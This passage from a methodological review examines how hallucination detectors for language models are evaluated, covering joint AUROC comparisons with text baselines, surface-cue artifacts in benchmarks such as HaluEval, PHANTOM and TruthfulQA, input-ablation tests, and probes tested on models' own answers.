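An example shows how much a gap of zero can hide. Suppose that a text classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both correct and hallucinated answers, and that the mean is 1 higher for hallucinated ones. If we draw one answer of each kind at random, the difference between their scores has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2. The classifier's AUROC is the probability that the hallucinated answer scores higher, which is Φ(1/√2) = 0.76, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

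Now suppose a probe's scores have the same distribution. Its AUROC is also 0.76, so the gap is zero and a rule that flags small gaps would flag the probe. But if the two scores are independent within each class, the difference between the summed scores of two random examples, one from each class, has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the AUROC of the sum is Φ(1) = 0.84.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy in Detecting Diseases With Group‐Tested Data*, give the general formula, which they credit to Su and Liu. For normally distributed scores, the best weighted sum has an AUROC of

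Φ(√(μᵀ(Σ₀ + Σ₁)⁻¹μ)),

where μ lists the differences in mean between the classes, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices within them. In the example, the result depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated within each class:

| Correlation | AUROC of each score | Gap | AUROC of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.77 |
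| 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |

A probe that only measured length would be close to the bottom row when compared with a length control. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* (2011) reports the same pattern in simulations of medical markers, where there was little left to gain once the correlation reached about 0.7.

The joint comparison can miss a real signal where surface cues are strongest. If the text score already had an AUROC of 0.98, adding the same independent signal would raise it only to 0.985. Medical statistics has long had this problem. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* (2025) describes it as a paradox that a marker with a statistically significant effect may barely change the AUROC of a good model. A tiny increase on HaluEval would therefore be weak evidence about whether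 the hidden states contain a real signal. The comparison needs a benchmark on which the text features predict the labels less well.

*One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) also recommends comparing a model of the established predictors with one that adds the new marker. It warns against using DeLong's method to test the increase in AUROC on the data used to fit the models. In simulations of 500 patients, that test gave a significant result for useless markers at most 0.6% of the time, when it should have done so 5% of the time. It detected one useful marker in 10% of simulations, while a likelihood-ratio test of the regression model detected it in 60%. The likelihood-ratio test does not suit a model trained with a penalty on thousands of hidden-state features, for which a paired bootstrap on held-out answers is more practical.

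### Joint comparisons of error detectors

Li and colleagues made such a comparison with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two cybersecurity tasks. The first task is answering multiple-choice questions. The second is giving the official identifier for an attack technique or software weakness from its description. In the second task, a response counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that does not exist.

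The baseline combines five groups of features: which answer the model gave, the answer's length and format, its wording, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. Each group has its own logistic regression, and another is trained on the five resulting scores, a method called stacking. The hidden states are added as a single sixth score, so their thousands of features cannot outweigh the other groups.

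| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |

Qwen's multiple-choice result resembles the example with two normal distributions. The gap is only 0.009, but the increase is 0.029, with an interval of 0.019 to 0.039. On identifiers the hidden states score well below the baseline and still add a little. (Li and colleagues computed the intervals from cross-validated predictions, so they may be somewhat too narrow.)

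The identifier task also shows that hidden states can score high alone and still add almost nothing when combined with other features. Qwen's hidden states reach an AUROC of 0.944 on this task, far above their 0.829 on multiple choice, but a classifier given only the identifier Qwen produced reaches 0.983. The same identifiers can occur in the training and test data, so a classifier can do well by memorizing which ones are fake.

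This baseline is broader than a text-only control because it includes token probabilities and repeated samples. When Li and colleagues removed those signals, adding hidden states increased the score by more, but the combined score fell. A larger increase may therefore only reflect a weaker baseline, so they recommend reporting the increase together with the scores for the baseline, the hidden states alone and the combination.

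An increase near zero may also result from the classifier. When Li and colleagues used a small neural network on Qwen's hidden states instead of logistic regression, the multiple-choice increase shrank to 0.0045, and its interval included zero. In *PARALLAX*, combining four detectors gave a lower AUROC than the best detector alone on both TruthfulQA (0.698 against 0.729) and RAGTruth (0.509 against 0.571).

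A joint classifier can also fail because of how its features are compressed. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested whether hidden states predict the correctness of answers from Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token. Several of the joint classifiers first compressed all the features with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations that vary most. Because there were 24,576 hidden-state features and only a handful of surface features, the surface features kept 0.011% of the weight in one dataset, and the joint classifier was in effect a hidden-state probe. On 680 logic questions, surface features scored 0.652, while hidden states and the joint classifier both scored 0.763. The reported increase of 0.111 was therefore just the difference between hidden states and surface features. Kirin's later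 tests compress only the hidden states and add the surface features afterwards.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Kirin's joint classifier reached 0.797 with surface features and hidden states together, compared with 0.731 for surface features alone and 0.745 for hidden states alone. But Kirin points out another flaw in this result. To keep the answer out of the text, the procedure cut each solution where the correct number first appeared, so the length of the remaining text depended on the label, and both the length features and the hidden states could detect this. Many of the labels also reflected a limit on length. With at most 224 new tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct, while in a rerun with 448 tokens, 94.2% of those that could be graded were correct. Joining features cannot correct these problems because the artifacts are already in the inputs and labels.

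### An increase can still come from wording

The calculation with two normal distributions doesn't specify what the signals measure. The text score might measure length while the probe measures how often the answer uses "not". Both signals would then be surface cues, but combining them would still raise the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84.

TruthfulQA shows how large this effect could be. In the audit by Namjoo and colleagues, six surface features reached an AUROC of 0.715, but only 0.592 without the two that measure negation. If a text baseline had only the other four features, adding hidden states could raise the AUROC by about 0.12 even if they contributed only information about negation.

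Li and colleagues observed something like this. Their main multiple-choice baseline included the text of the option the model chose but not the rest of its response, which for Llama usually included an explanation. When they added the full response to the baseline, the gain from adding Llama's hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039, while the combined score hardly changed (0.806 to 0.808). About a third of the hidden states' apparent contribution was therefore available from text the baseline had left out. For Qwen, which typically gave only a letter, the gain barely changed.

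Kirin's results support the same conclusion. After the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic questions, before the model had stated an answer, a probe on its hidden states predicted whether it would eventually be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probabilities. A classifier on word frequencies reached 0.641, and DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to predict correctness from the same text, reached 0.770. If the word-frequency classifier had been the only text control, the hidden states would have seemed to contain information that the text lacked. The DeBERTa result is not stable, however, because it fell to 0.523 when Kirin labeled each response by the first final answer it gave rather than the last. DeBERTa did match the probe again on a second set of questions that used the stricter labels.

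The baseline also lacked a measure of question difficulty. On the second set, hidden states added 0.153 over token probabilities alone. When the baseline also included facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it required, hidden states added 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Part of that drop may come from the corrected compression, which Kirin introduced at the same point.

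A fine-tuned text model is a demanding baseline, but beating it would not show that hidden states contain information about how the model produced its answer. They may only reflect a good representation of the text, like the observer model's hidden states in *Grounding Probes*. The baseline should also include another model's hidden states, to test whether the answering model's contain information that the other model's lack.

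Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. On the full test sets, a model's own states had little or no advantage over the best alternative. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one would succeed also predicted success for the other. On the questions where the models differed, a model's own states did better in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but had no advantage in mathematics.

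Ashuach and colleagues take the factual result as evidence of private knowledge that the full test sets had hidden. But the questions were selected because the two models differ on them, with one right and the other wrong, so a probe that relies on signs of the other model's success will be misled. Some of the 5% may therefore reflect this handicap rather than information specific to the model's own states. Training one probe on the other model's states and a second on the joined states of both models would allow a comparison on all the questions.

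## Does the detector need the question, the source passage or the reasoning?

Many detectors come with a claim about which part of their input they rely on. A detector of unsupported answers is meant to compare the answer with the source passage, and a detector of faulty reasoning is meant to assess the reasoning. Comparing a detector with a text baseline does not test such a claim, but researchers can test it by removing or replacing the relevant part of the input. If the AUROC hardly changes, the detector did not need that part on this benchmark.

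One version of the test trains a new detector on the reduced input. This measures how well the remaining parts predict the label, but not whether the original detector relies on them. The other version keeps the original detector and edits its input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with language models that look for errors in a record of events. It moves a cue to a different place in the record and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the model's verdict must come from moving the cue. However, a detector trained on complete inputs may fail on a reduced one just because it has never processed anything like it.

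### Removing the source passage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from passages found by a search. In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, a paper on the ICML 2026 programme, Magata and Shimomura tested whether hallucination probes use those passages. They ran prewritten answers through a model under three conditions: the answer alone, the question and answer, and the question, passage and answer. Their probes used changes in hidden states during processing and the next-token predictions read off at each layer.

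They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an answer raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the area is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores the proportion of hallucinated answers in the data. The baseline therefore differs between benchmarks, unlike the AUROC baseline, which is always 0.5.

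On PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the probes reached an AUPRC of 0.97 with the full input. The answer alone gave 80.6% of the signal above the baseline. In symbols, the share is

(AUPRC with the answer alone − *π*) / (AUPRC with the full input − *π*),

where *π* is the proportion of hallucinated answers. PHANTOM pairs hallucinated answers with faithful ones. If the test data kept that balance, *π* is 0.5 and the answer alone had an AUPRC of about 0.5 + 0.806 × 0.47 = 0.88.

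A probe without access to the passage therefore achieves most of the full probe's performance. But the percentage may understate what the rest of the input adds, because gains are harder to make as the score approaches 1. Going from 0.88 to 0.97 closes three quarters of the gap to a perfect score. The remaining 19.4% comes from the question and the passage together, and only the condition with question and answer can separate their contributions. Magata and Shimomura describe PHANTOM as a mixed case rather than a pure artifact. In their most extreme case, a stress test, a probe given only the answer scored nearly as high as one given the full input. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the wrong answers for that test, following specified error types, after being given the question, the passage and the correct answer, much as ChatGPT did for HaluEval.

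The lengths of PHANTOM's answers help explain the result. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared 15,443 pairs of answers without running any detector.

| Words per answer | Shortest | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 28 | 55 | 67 | 88 | 76.5 |
| Faithful | 1 | 2 | 25 | 55 | 35.0 |

Half of the faithful answers are shorter than every hallucinated answer, and the next quarter are no longer than three quarters of the hallucinated ones. Length alone therefore has an AUROC of at least 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69, and the true figure is probably around 0.8. Many of the faithful answers are brief extracts from the filing, while the hallucinated ones are all at least about a sentence long. Llama-3.3-70B wrote both kinds, so authorship can't explain the difference. Repeating the answer-only test on answers matched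 for length, like the sets of 746 to 2,208 that Ansari and Agrahari built, would show how much of the 0.88 comes from length.

On TruthfulQA, which has short answers and no source passages, Magata and Shimomura found that the answer alone separated the classes much less well, and that adding the question brought modest but consistent gains. This makes sense because the same form of answer can be true for one TruthfulQA question and false for another. The answer alone still provides a cue, however, as the six-feature audit of TruthfulQA showed.

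Magata and Shimomura added two controls, a label shuffle and a hash-answer control, to check that the answer-only result did not come from a fault in their procedure. The hash-answer control presumably replaces each answer with a meaningless string computed from it. If a probe could still separate the strings, label information would have to be leaking through something other than the wording, such as the order of the examples. Magata and Shimomura conclude that the signal lies in the natural sequence of the answer's tokens. The controls rule out simple leakage, but the signal could still be an artifact, because the token sequence includes length and style as well as facts. Hashes normally all have the same length, so replacing answers with them removes both the length cue and the meaning.

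### Cues that no single part contains

Even if an answer-only probe had scored at chance on PHANTOM, the benchmark could still have contained artifacts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this problem with datasets they built for natural language inference. In one, they made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different one of the three possible labels, and replaced each premise with the name of its label. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis cannot beat chance, because every hypothesis appears once with each label, but one that also sees the premise gets every example right by reading the label there.

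Testing the premise alone would expose that trick, so they built another dataset in which neither part is enough to predict the label. They put one code word in the premise and one in the hypothesis. A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction, and A with D neutral, and they arranged the other combinations so that no single word identified a label. A classifier therefore needs both parts to decode the label, and with both it can do so perfectly.

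Real data can contain cues of this kind. On SNLI, a hypothesis-only version of the language model BERT was 70.1% accurate. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which accounts for the 15% of "hard" examples mentioned earlier. In one example, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying, and the premise's last noun was "camera". In similar training examples, the children near cameras were smiling, so the pair usually had the label "contradiction", even though a camera doesn't rule out crying.

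A hallucination benchmark could contain a cue hidden in the same way. Suppose hallucinated answers were long for "when" questions and short for "why" questions, and correct answers were the reverse, with equal numbers of each. Neither answer length nor question type would predict hallucination alone, but together they would identify every hallucination.

In a less artificial example from PHANTOM, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of each answer's three-word sequences that also appear in the source passage. The median is 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for hallucinated ones. The middle half of the hallucinated answers range from 0.241 to 0.453, whereas the middle half of the faithful ones range from 0.150 to 0.908, because some copy the filing almost word for word and others paraphrase it loosely. An answer-only probe cannot compute this overlap, but a probe that processes the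 passage might. The gain from 0.88 to 0.97 could therefore come partly from recognizing copied text. Copied text is usually supported, so this is a legitimate use of the passage up to a point, but it is not the same as checking whether a claim follows from the filing.

One could test this by giving a text-only control the overlap score and the answer's length. Another test is to change a single figure in the passage so that it contradicts a faithful answer. This hardly affects the overlap, so a detector that checks whether the passage supports the answer should raise its score much more than one that measures copying.

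### Predicting failure from the question

Hidden states taken before the model answers can't reflect the answer's wording, but a predictor that uses them may still depend on the question more than on what the model knows. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measure this with the approximate question-side effect (AQE). On ParaRel, a collection of factual questions in 31 domains, they proceed as follows:

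1. LLaMA-3-8B answers the questions, and each answer is marked right or wrong against the answer key.
2. A small neural network learns to predict the marks from LLaMA's hidden state at the point where the answer begins. Its AUROC is 0.888.
3. Another network of the same design learns to predict the same marks from the question as represented by sBERT, a sentence-embedding model with only 22.7 million parameters. sBERT has no access to LLaMA. The AUROC is 0.826, and this is the AQE.
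4. Subtracting the AQE from LLaMA's result leaves 0.062, which they attribute to LLaMA's awareness of its own knowledge.

Measured from chance, sBERT gets 84% of the probe's advantage without any information about the model whose mistakes it predicts.

Seo and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A model's knowledge may be weaker in some domains than in others. Accuracy also depends on the question's format, and on Mintaka, another question set, LLaMA answered 73% of yes/no questions correctly but only 40% of those with numerical answers. Some answer keys are also incomplete. For the ParaRel question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work, the key lists only "physics", so a model that correctly answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A predictor can then do well by learning that answers to questions about fields of work are usually marked wrong.

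Only the incomplete answer key is clearly an artifact. If a model really is weaker in history, a warning on history questions is useful as long as users ask a similar mix of questions. But such a warning doesn't show that the detector can separate the model's correct history answers from its wrong ones.

To reduce these effects, Seo and colleagues trained the ParaRel predictors on 15 domains and tested them on the other 16. They made similar changes to three other datasets, by dropping question types that are easy to guess or separating the domains.

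| Questions | sBERT, question only | Probe on LLaMA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, fewer types and new domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
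| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

(The differences follow from the AUROCs in the table. The paper prints 0.085 for the original Mintaka and 0.122 for the original HotpotQA, which do not match its own results for those sets.)

Both predictors score lower on every revised set, so their original scores depended partly on the mix of questions. The evidence is mixed for Seo and colleagues' other conclusion, that probes make more use of information about the model once the shortcuts are gone. They base it on growth in the probe's lead over sBERT, but that lead doubles on ParaRel, barely changes on Mintaka, and falls by more than half on Explain, which asks for open-ended explanations of named topics. Even on ParaRel, the lead may have grown only because sBERT's lower score left more room for improvement. In the original test, sBERT was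 0.174 short of a perfect score, and the probe made up 35% of that shortfall. With new domains, the shortfall was 0.424, and the probe made up 30%.

Subtraction has the same problem here as it did for the gap between a probe and a text baseline. Suppose one of the two independent scores in the earlier example (0.76 each, 0.84 together) described the question and the other described the model's knowledge. Subtracting the question's score from the combined score would credit the model's knowledge with 0.08, although its score alone is 0.26 above chance. Seo and colleagues present AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, which assigns credit to the parts of a system. The full Shapley value averages what a part adds when it is added first and when it is added last, which here would be 0.17. AQE uses only the case where the model's knowledge is added last.

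The result also depends on sBERT extracting as much from the question as LLaMA does. If sBERT misses something, such as how obscure a person is, the difference attributed to LLaMA's self-awareness includes it. Using a larger language model's hidden states, as Ashuach and colleagues did, would be a stricter control.

One result from the AQE experiments suggests that a detector may transfer better with less information about the question. Seo and colleagues told LLaMA to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This average had an AUROC of 0.692 on the original ParaRel, far below the probe, but 0.731 on the new domains, where the probe had 0.703.

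### Blocking the question inside the model

AQE compares separately trained predictors. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, instead kept a trained probe fixed and changed its input. Their method relies on attention, which lets each token in a language model draw on earlier ones. They used twelve models' own answers to questions from four datasets. They blocked attention to the question's key words, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", in every layer up to the one the probe uses, and checked whether the probe's prediction changed.

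The probe's estimate shifted a great deal for some answers and hardly moved for others. Blocking randomly chosen words of the question had a negligible effect, so the shifts don't come from disruption in general. Luo and colleagues call an answer question-anchored if the verdict flips and answer-anchored if it doesn't. When they ran only the answer through the model, without the question, the estimates for answer-anchored cases again stayed about the same. A single AUROC for the whole test set can therefore hide that a probe uses the question for some answers and ignores it for others.

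They also found that question-anchored answers are more often correct and concern better-known people and things. They infer that truthfulness signals depend on the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and otherwise come from patterns in the answer itself. However, the way they formed the groups could by itself produce the difference in accuracy. If blocking the question makes every answer look less well supported, the probe's verdict can flip only from "correct" to "hallucinated". The question-anchored group would then contain only answers first classified as correct, most of which are correct. Answers already classified as hallucinated would fall in the answer-anchored group. Comparing the groups separately among correct answers and among hallucinated ones would avoid this.

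### Changing the final answer but not the reasoning

Some detectors are designed for responses in which a model writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, ask whether these detectors assess the reasoning or only the answer at the end. They use two edits:

- FORCE replaces the final answer in every response with the correct one, in standard wording.
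- REMOVE deletes the lines that announce the final answer.

Both leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged, and every response keeps its original label. A response that reached a wrong answer still counts as hallucinated after FORCE corrects its last line. A detector that assesses the reasoning should still flag it.

Zollicoffer and colleagues applied the edits to responses from five models on four benchmarks, with ten responses to each question. One of the detectors they tested, RACE, takes reasoning into account by design (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025, *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*). RACE first uses a small language model to extract the steps that lead to the answer. Its score is the sum of four parts: how far these steps contradict the other responses, how much the sampled answers disagree, how poorly the steps predict those answers,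 and what share of the names and other entities in the full reasoning is missing from the extracted steps.

The table shows results for two of the twenty combinations of model and benchmark. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MATH-500 has 500 competition problems.

| Detector | GPQA Diamond, Gemma-3-27B: FORCE | REMOVE | MATH-500, GPT-OSS-120B: FORCE | REMOVE |
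|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match repetition | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.580 |
| Semantic negentropy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.774 |
| BERTScore consistency | 0.645 | 0.645 | 0.637 | 0.687 |
| RACE | 0.243 | 0.590 | 0.569 | 0.638 |
| TRACT | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.694 | 0.697 |

RACE reaches an AUROC of 0.590 on GPQA Diamond under REMOVE, with a margin of error of at least about ±0.08 because the benchmark has so few questions. Under FORCE, its AUROC falls to 0.243. RACE still separates the two kinds of response, but it now usually gives higher hallucination scores to the originally correct ones. Reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.757.

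This is strong evidence that RACE's score depends on the final answer. RACE is designed so that the answer affects which steps the extractor selects, how much weight each step gets, and the two parts that use the sampled answers directly. But the size of the change is weaker evidence of how RACE works on ordinary responses. Wang and colleagues trained the extractor on summaries that lead to the given answer. With FORCE, the extractor has to find steps towards a correct answer in reasoning that led to a different one, which it was never trained to do.

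### When a score has to change, or can't

For some detectors, FORCE guarantees an AUROC of 0.5. Exact-match repetition measures how often the sampled responses give the same answer. FORCE makes all the answers identical, so every question gets the same score and every pair is a tie. The AUROC is 0.500 in all twenty combinations, both for exact-match repetition and for semantic negentropy, which measures whether the answers agree in meaning. The result would be the same even if agreement between answers were an excellent sign of correctness. Agreement is a real signal about the model's confidence, not an artifact, and neither method was designed to check reasoning. The FORCE result counts against a detector only if someone claims that the detector checks reasoning.

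REMOVE may leave the final answer in the text. Semantic negentropy's AUROC on MATH-500 recovers to 0.774 when the announcement is deleted rather than replaced. The last step of a calculation often contains the result, so the method can probably still compare answers.

Zollicoffer and colleagues propose TRACT as a detector that passes both tests. It uses eleven simple measurements of the text, including the number of question marks, step length, whether words such as "perhaps" and "might" become more frequent, and how much vocabulary the ten responses share at the midpoint and at the end. On GPQA Diamond with Gemma, its AUROC is 0.739 under both edits.

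TRACT is stable under FORCE and REMOVE by design, because it deletes the lines that state the answer before it measures anything. FORCE changes only those lines and REMOVE deletes them, so TRACT should receive the same text in both cases. A word counter with the same filter would be equally stable. BERTScore consistency, which compares the wording of whole responses, is just as stable on GPQA Diamond, perhaps because one line makes little difference to a long text. TRACT's stability is less notable than its score of 0.739 without the stated answer.

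Even that figure may depend partly on the answer, because the vocabulary that TRACT compares at the end comes from the last remaining step, which may state the result. The measurements of shared vocabulary and repeated names alone reach 0.803 on MATH-500, averaged over the five models, compared with 0.675 on GPQA Diamond. TRACT's score can also change when the responses are edited. With GPT-OSS-120B on MATH-500, it falls from 0.813 to about 0.69 to 0.70 after FORCE or REMOVE. If the filter caught every announcement, all three scores would be the same. A fair report of these tests needs the unedited score next to the two edited ones.

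The labels limit what any detector can achieve here, because they record whether the original answer was correct rather than whether the reasoning was sound. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It guesses right on 15% of all questions, so 15 of every 55 correct answers rest on unsound reasoning. A perfect judge of reasoning would have an AUROC of only 0.86 against these labels.

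### Hedging as evidence

Length is an artifact in HaluEval, but surface cues such as hedging and step length need not be. The same model wrote all the responses that TRACT scores, and nobody told it to hedge when it was wrong. If a model hedges, restarts and writes longer steps when it is uncertain, and is also wrong more often then, those habits are evidence of error and will remain so in use for as long as the model keeps them. Some of the answer-anchored signals that Luo and colleagues found may reflect habits of this kind.

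TRACT is also less likely than a probe to learn an artifact, because it gives each measurement a fixed positive or negative weight instead of fitting the weights to labeled answers. Choices made while developing TRACT could still reflect these benchmarks. Across the twenty combinations, its AUROC averages 0.67 under FORCE, compared with 0.53 for RACE.

The habits vary a lot between models. On a benchmark about tracking objects as people swap them, TRACT reaches 0.841 for Nemotron-30B but 0.446 for Amazon's Nova Pro, which is slightly worse than guessing. An instruction to write confidently might also remove the hedges without making the answers more accurate. A detector like TRACT therefore needs testing on each model and prompt it will be used with. Its success is not evidence about hidden states, because it never uses them.

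Zollicoffer and colleagues also combined TRACT with other detectors and report average gains of 0.05 to 0.20 over TRACT alone. They take this as a sign that TRACT contributes something the others lack, but a gain over TRACT alone measures what the other detector adds. They also picked the best partner for each benchmark after seeing the results. To measure what TRACT adds, they would need to choose the partner in advance and report the gain over that partner alone.

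TRACT's evaluation also lacks a question-only control. TRACT gives each question one score based on all ten responses, so it can predict which questions the model is likely to get wrong, but it cannot distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. Hard questions may produce long, hesitant reasoning in any model, and sBERT predicted LLaMA's failures on ParaRel quite well from the questions alone. Running the same kind of predictor on the questions in GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 would show how much of TRACT's 0.739 or 0.694 requires the reasoning.

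## Does the signal survive when the model writes its own answers?

A deployed detector scores answers that the model has just written, so the most direct test is to have the model answer the benchmark's questions itself. In each of two 2026 papers, a detector that scored well on prewritten answers lost most or all of its advantage over chance when tested on a model's own answers.

### Two scores that collapsed

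Hussain and Kantarcioglu reran DRIFT on HaluEval with freely generated answers. The AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, a loss of about three quarters of the probe's margin over chance. They conclude that the artifact accounts for most of the original score.

The new answers also needed new labels, and the paper does not give their source. Poor labels alone probably don't explain the drop. If labeling errors are unrelated to the detector's score, labels that are right only 75% of the time in each class would lower a true AUROC of 0.96 to 0.73, and reaching 0.62 would require labels that are right only about 63% of the time. A difference in the kind of mistake may explain more of the drop. ChatGPT wrote a wrong answer to every HaluEval question on request, while a model answering freely goes wrong mainly on questions it finds hard. The paper also reports no text-only control on the new answers,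 so even the remaining 0.62 could come from answer length.

A bigger problem is that the starting AUROC of 0.96 is uncertain. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu test how well DRIFT transfers between datasets, they list its AUROC as 0.640 when trained and tested on HaluEval, without explaining the difference. Measured from 0.640, the probe's AUROC falls by only 0.02 on freely generated answers. A drop is plausible because HaluEval's length cue is strong, but the published figure of 0.34 is not a reliable measure of the artifact.

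The other test is the small pilot by Lee and colleagues, in which a direction learned from prewritten TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote itself. The fairest comparison is the single direction's AUROC of 0.815 on prewritten TruthfulQA answers in the base version of the same model. With 447 correct and 370 hallucinated answers, the margin of error is about ±0.04, so the direction ranks Qwen's own answers at best very slightly better than chance.

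Lee and colleagues also computed the direction between the class averages of Qwen's own answers. Its cosine with the prewritten direction was −0.095, so the two are nearly orthogonal. This is weaker evidence than the AUROC because sampling noise is large in averages over a few hundred answers in 3,584 dimensions, and it pulls the cosine towards zero even when the underlying directions are related.

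### A real signal can fail this test too

A detector could respond to something real inside the model, ignore wording completely, and still fall to chance on the model's own answers. A signal that disappears on those answers is therefore not necessarily an artifact.

Suppose a detector measures perfectly whether an answer matches the one the model would give, and scores an answer high when it does not match. The model answers a share *p* of the questions correctly. In a benchmark with one correct and one hallucinated answer per question, a random hallucinated answer gets a high score with probability *p*, and a random correct answer gets one with probability 1 − *p*. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

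*p*² + ½ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*.

If the model is right 90% of the time, the detector has an AUROC of 0.90 on prewritten answers. When the model writes the answers itself, the AUROC is 0.5, because every answer matches the model's own by definition and so gets the same score.

The pilot's results do not fit this explanation well. Qwen was right on 55% of the questions, so a detector that only checked whether an answer agreed with Qwen's own would reach an AUROC of only about 0.55 on prewritten answers, far below the single direction's 0.815 or the full probe's 0.943. It could do better if it measured degrees of agreement, or if Qwen would reject some of the false answers that TruthfulQA lists for a question Qwen gets wrong. Even so, the probe probably uses something besides the answer Qwen would give, possibly wording or knowledge that Qwen's hidden states contain but its answers do not reflect.

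### One shift in the average hidden state

The pilot is a side experiment in a paper about the geometry of the signal. Lee and colleagues studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 4,135 prewritten answers from TruthfulQA, 20,000 replies from HaluEval's dialogue part and 5,848 from FaithDial, another dialogue dataset. They define the mean shift as

δ = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ is the average hidden state of the hallucinated answers and μ₀ that of the correct ones. They then measured how well different classifiers do with and without it.

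| Classifier | Mean AUROC, nine combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no regularization | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 regularization | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing δ | 0.499 |

The class averages are 1.52 standard deviations apart along δ. If the scores were normally distributed, that would give an AUROC of Φ(1.52/√2) = 0.86, close to the observed 0.834. Yet δ accounts for less than 3% of the total variance in the hidden states.

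The remaining gap, from 0.834 to 0.952, arises because δ is not the best direction to project onto when the features are correlated. Linear discriminant analysis instead projects onto Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, and so gives less weight to noisy directions. With about 4,000 dimensions, Σ is hard to estimate, so the researchers shrink the estimate towards a simpler matrix. This closes 73% of the gap. A small neural network never differs from regularized logistic regression by more than 0.002. But a difference in word count or an opening "No" would also shift the average hidden state, so we cannot tell from the geometry what the shift represents.

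The paper's five arguments that the shift is not an artifact vary a lot in strength. The length check is sound, but length is not TruthfulQA's main cue (alone, it has an AUROC of only 0.546). In the audit by Namjoo and colleagues, most of the classifier's advantage on TruthfulQA came from negation. Lee and colleagues did not test negation or any other feature of the wording. A classifier that used short word sequences from the same answers would have been a more relevant control.

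The way Lee and colleagues split the data may also matter. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so 4,135 answers is about five per question, and several of these often say much the same thing. Lee and colleagues describe folds that preserve the proportion of labels but don't mention keeping each question's answers together. If they split the answers at random, nearly every test answer had another answer to the same question in the training data, often a paraphrase with the same label. This could raise the probe's score without any general signal. It can't fully explain the result, because when they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, the mean shifts in the two halves had a cosine of about 0.85. Something common to all the categories separates the classes, but it could be either truth or a habit of wording.

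The argument from deletion has no evidential value, because removing δ from the hidden states would reduce detection to chance on any dataset, whether the classes differed in truth or only in length. Removing δ makes the two class averages identical. When all the weights in a logistic regression are zero, the slope of its loss is proportional to the difference between the class averages, so that slope is now zero. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are then the best solution, and a classifier with zero weights performs at chance.

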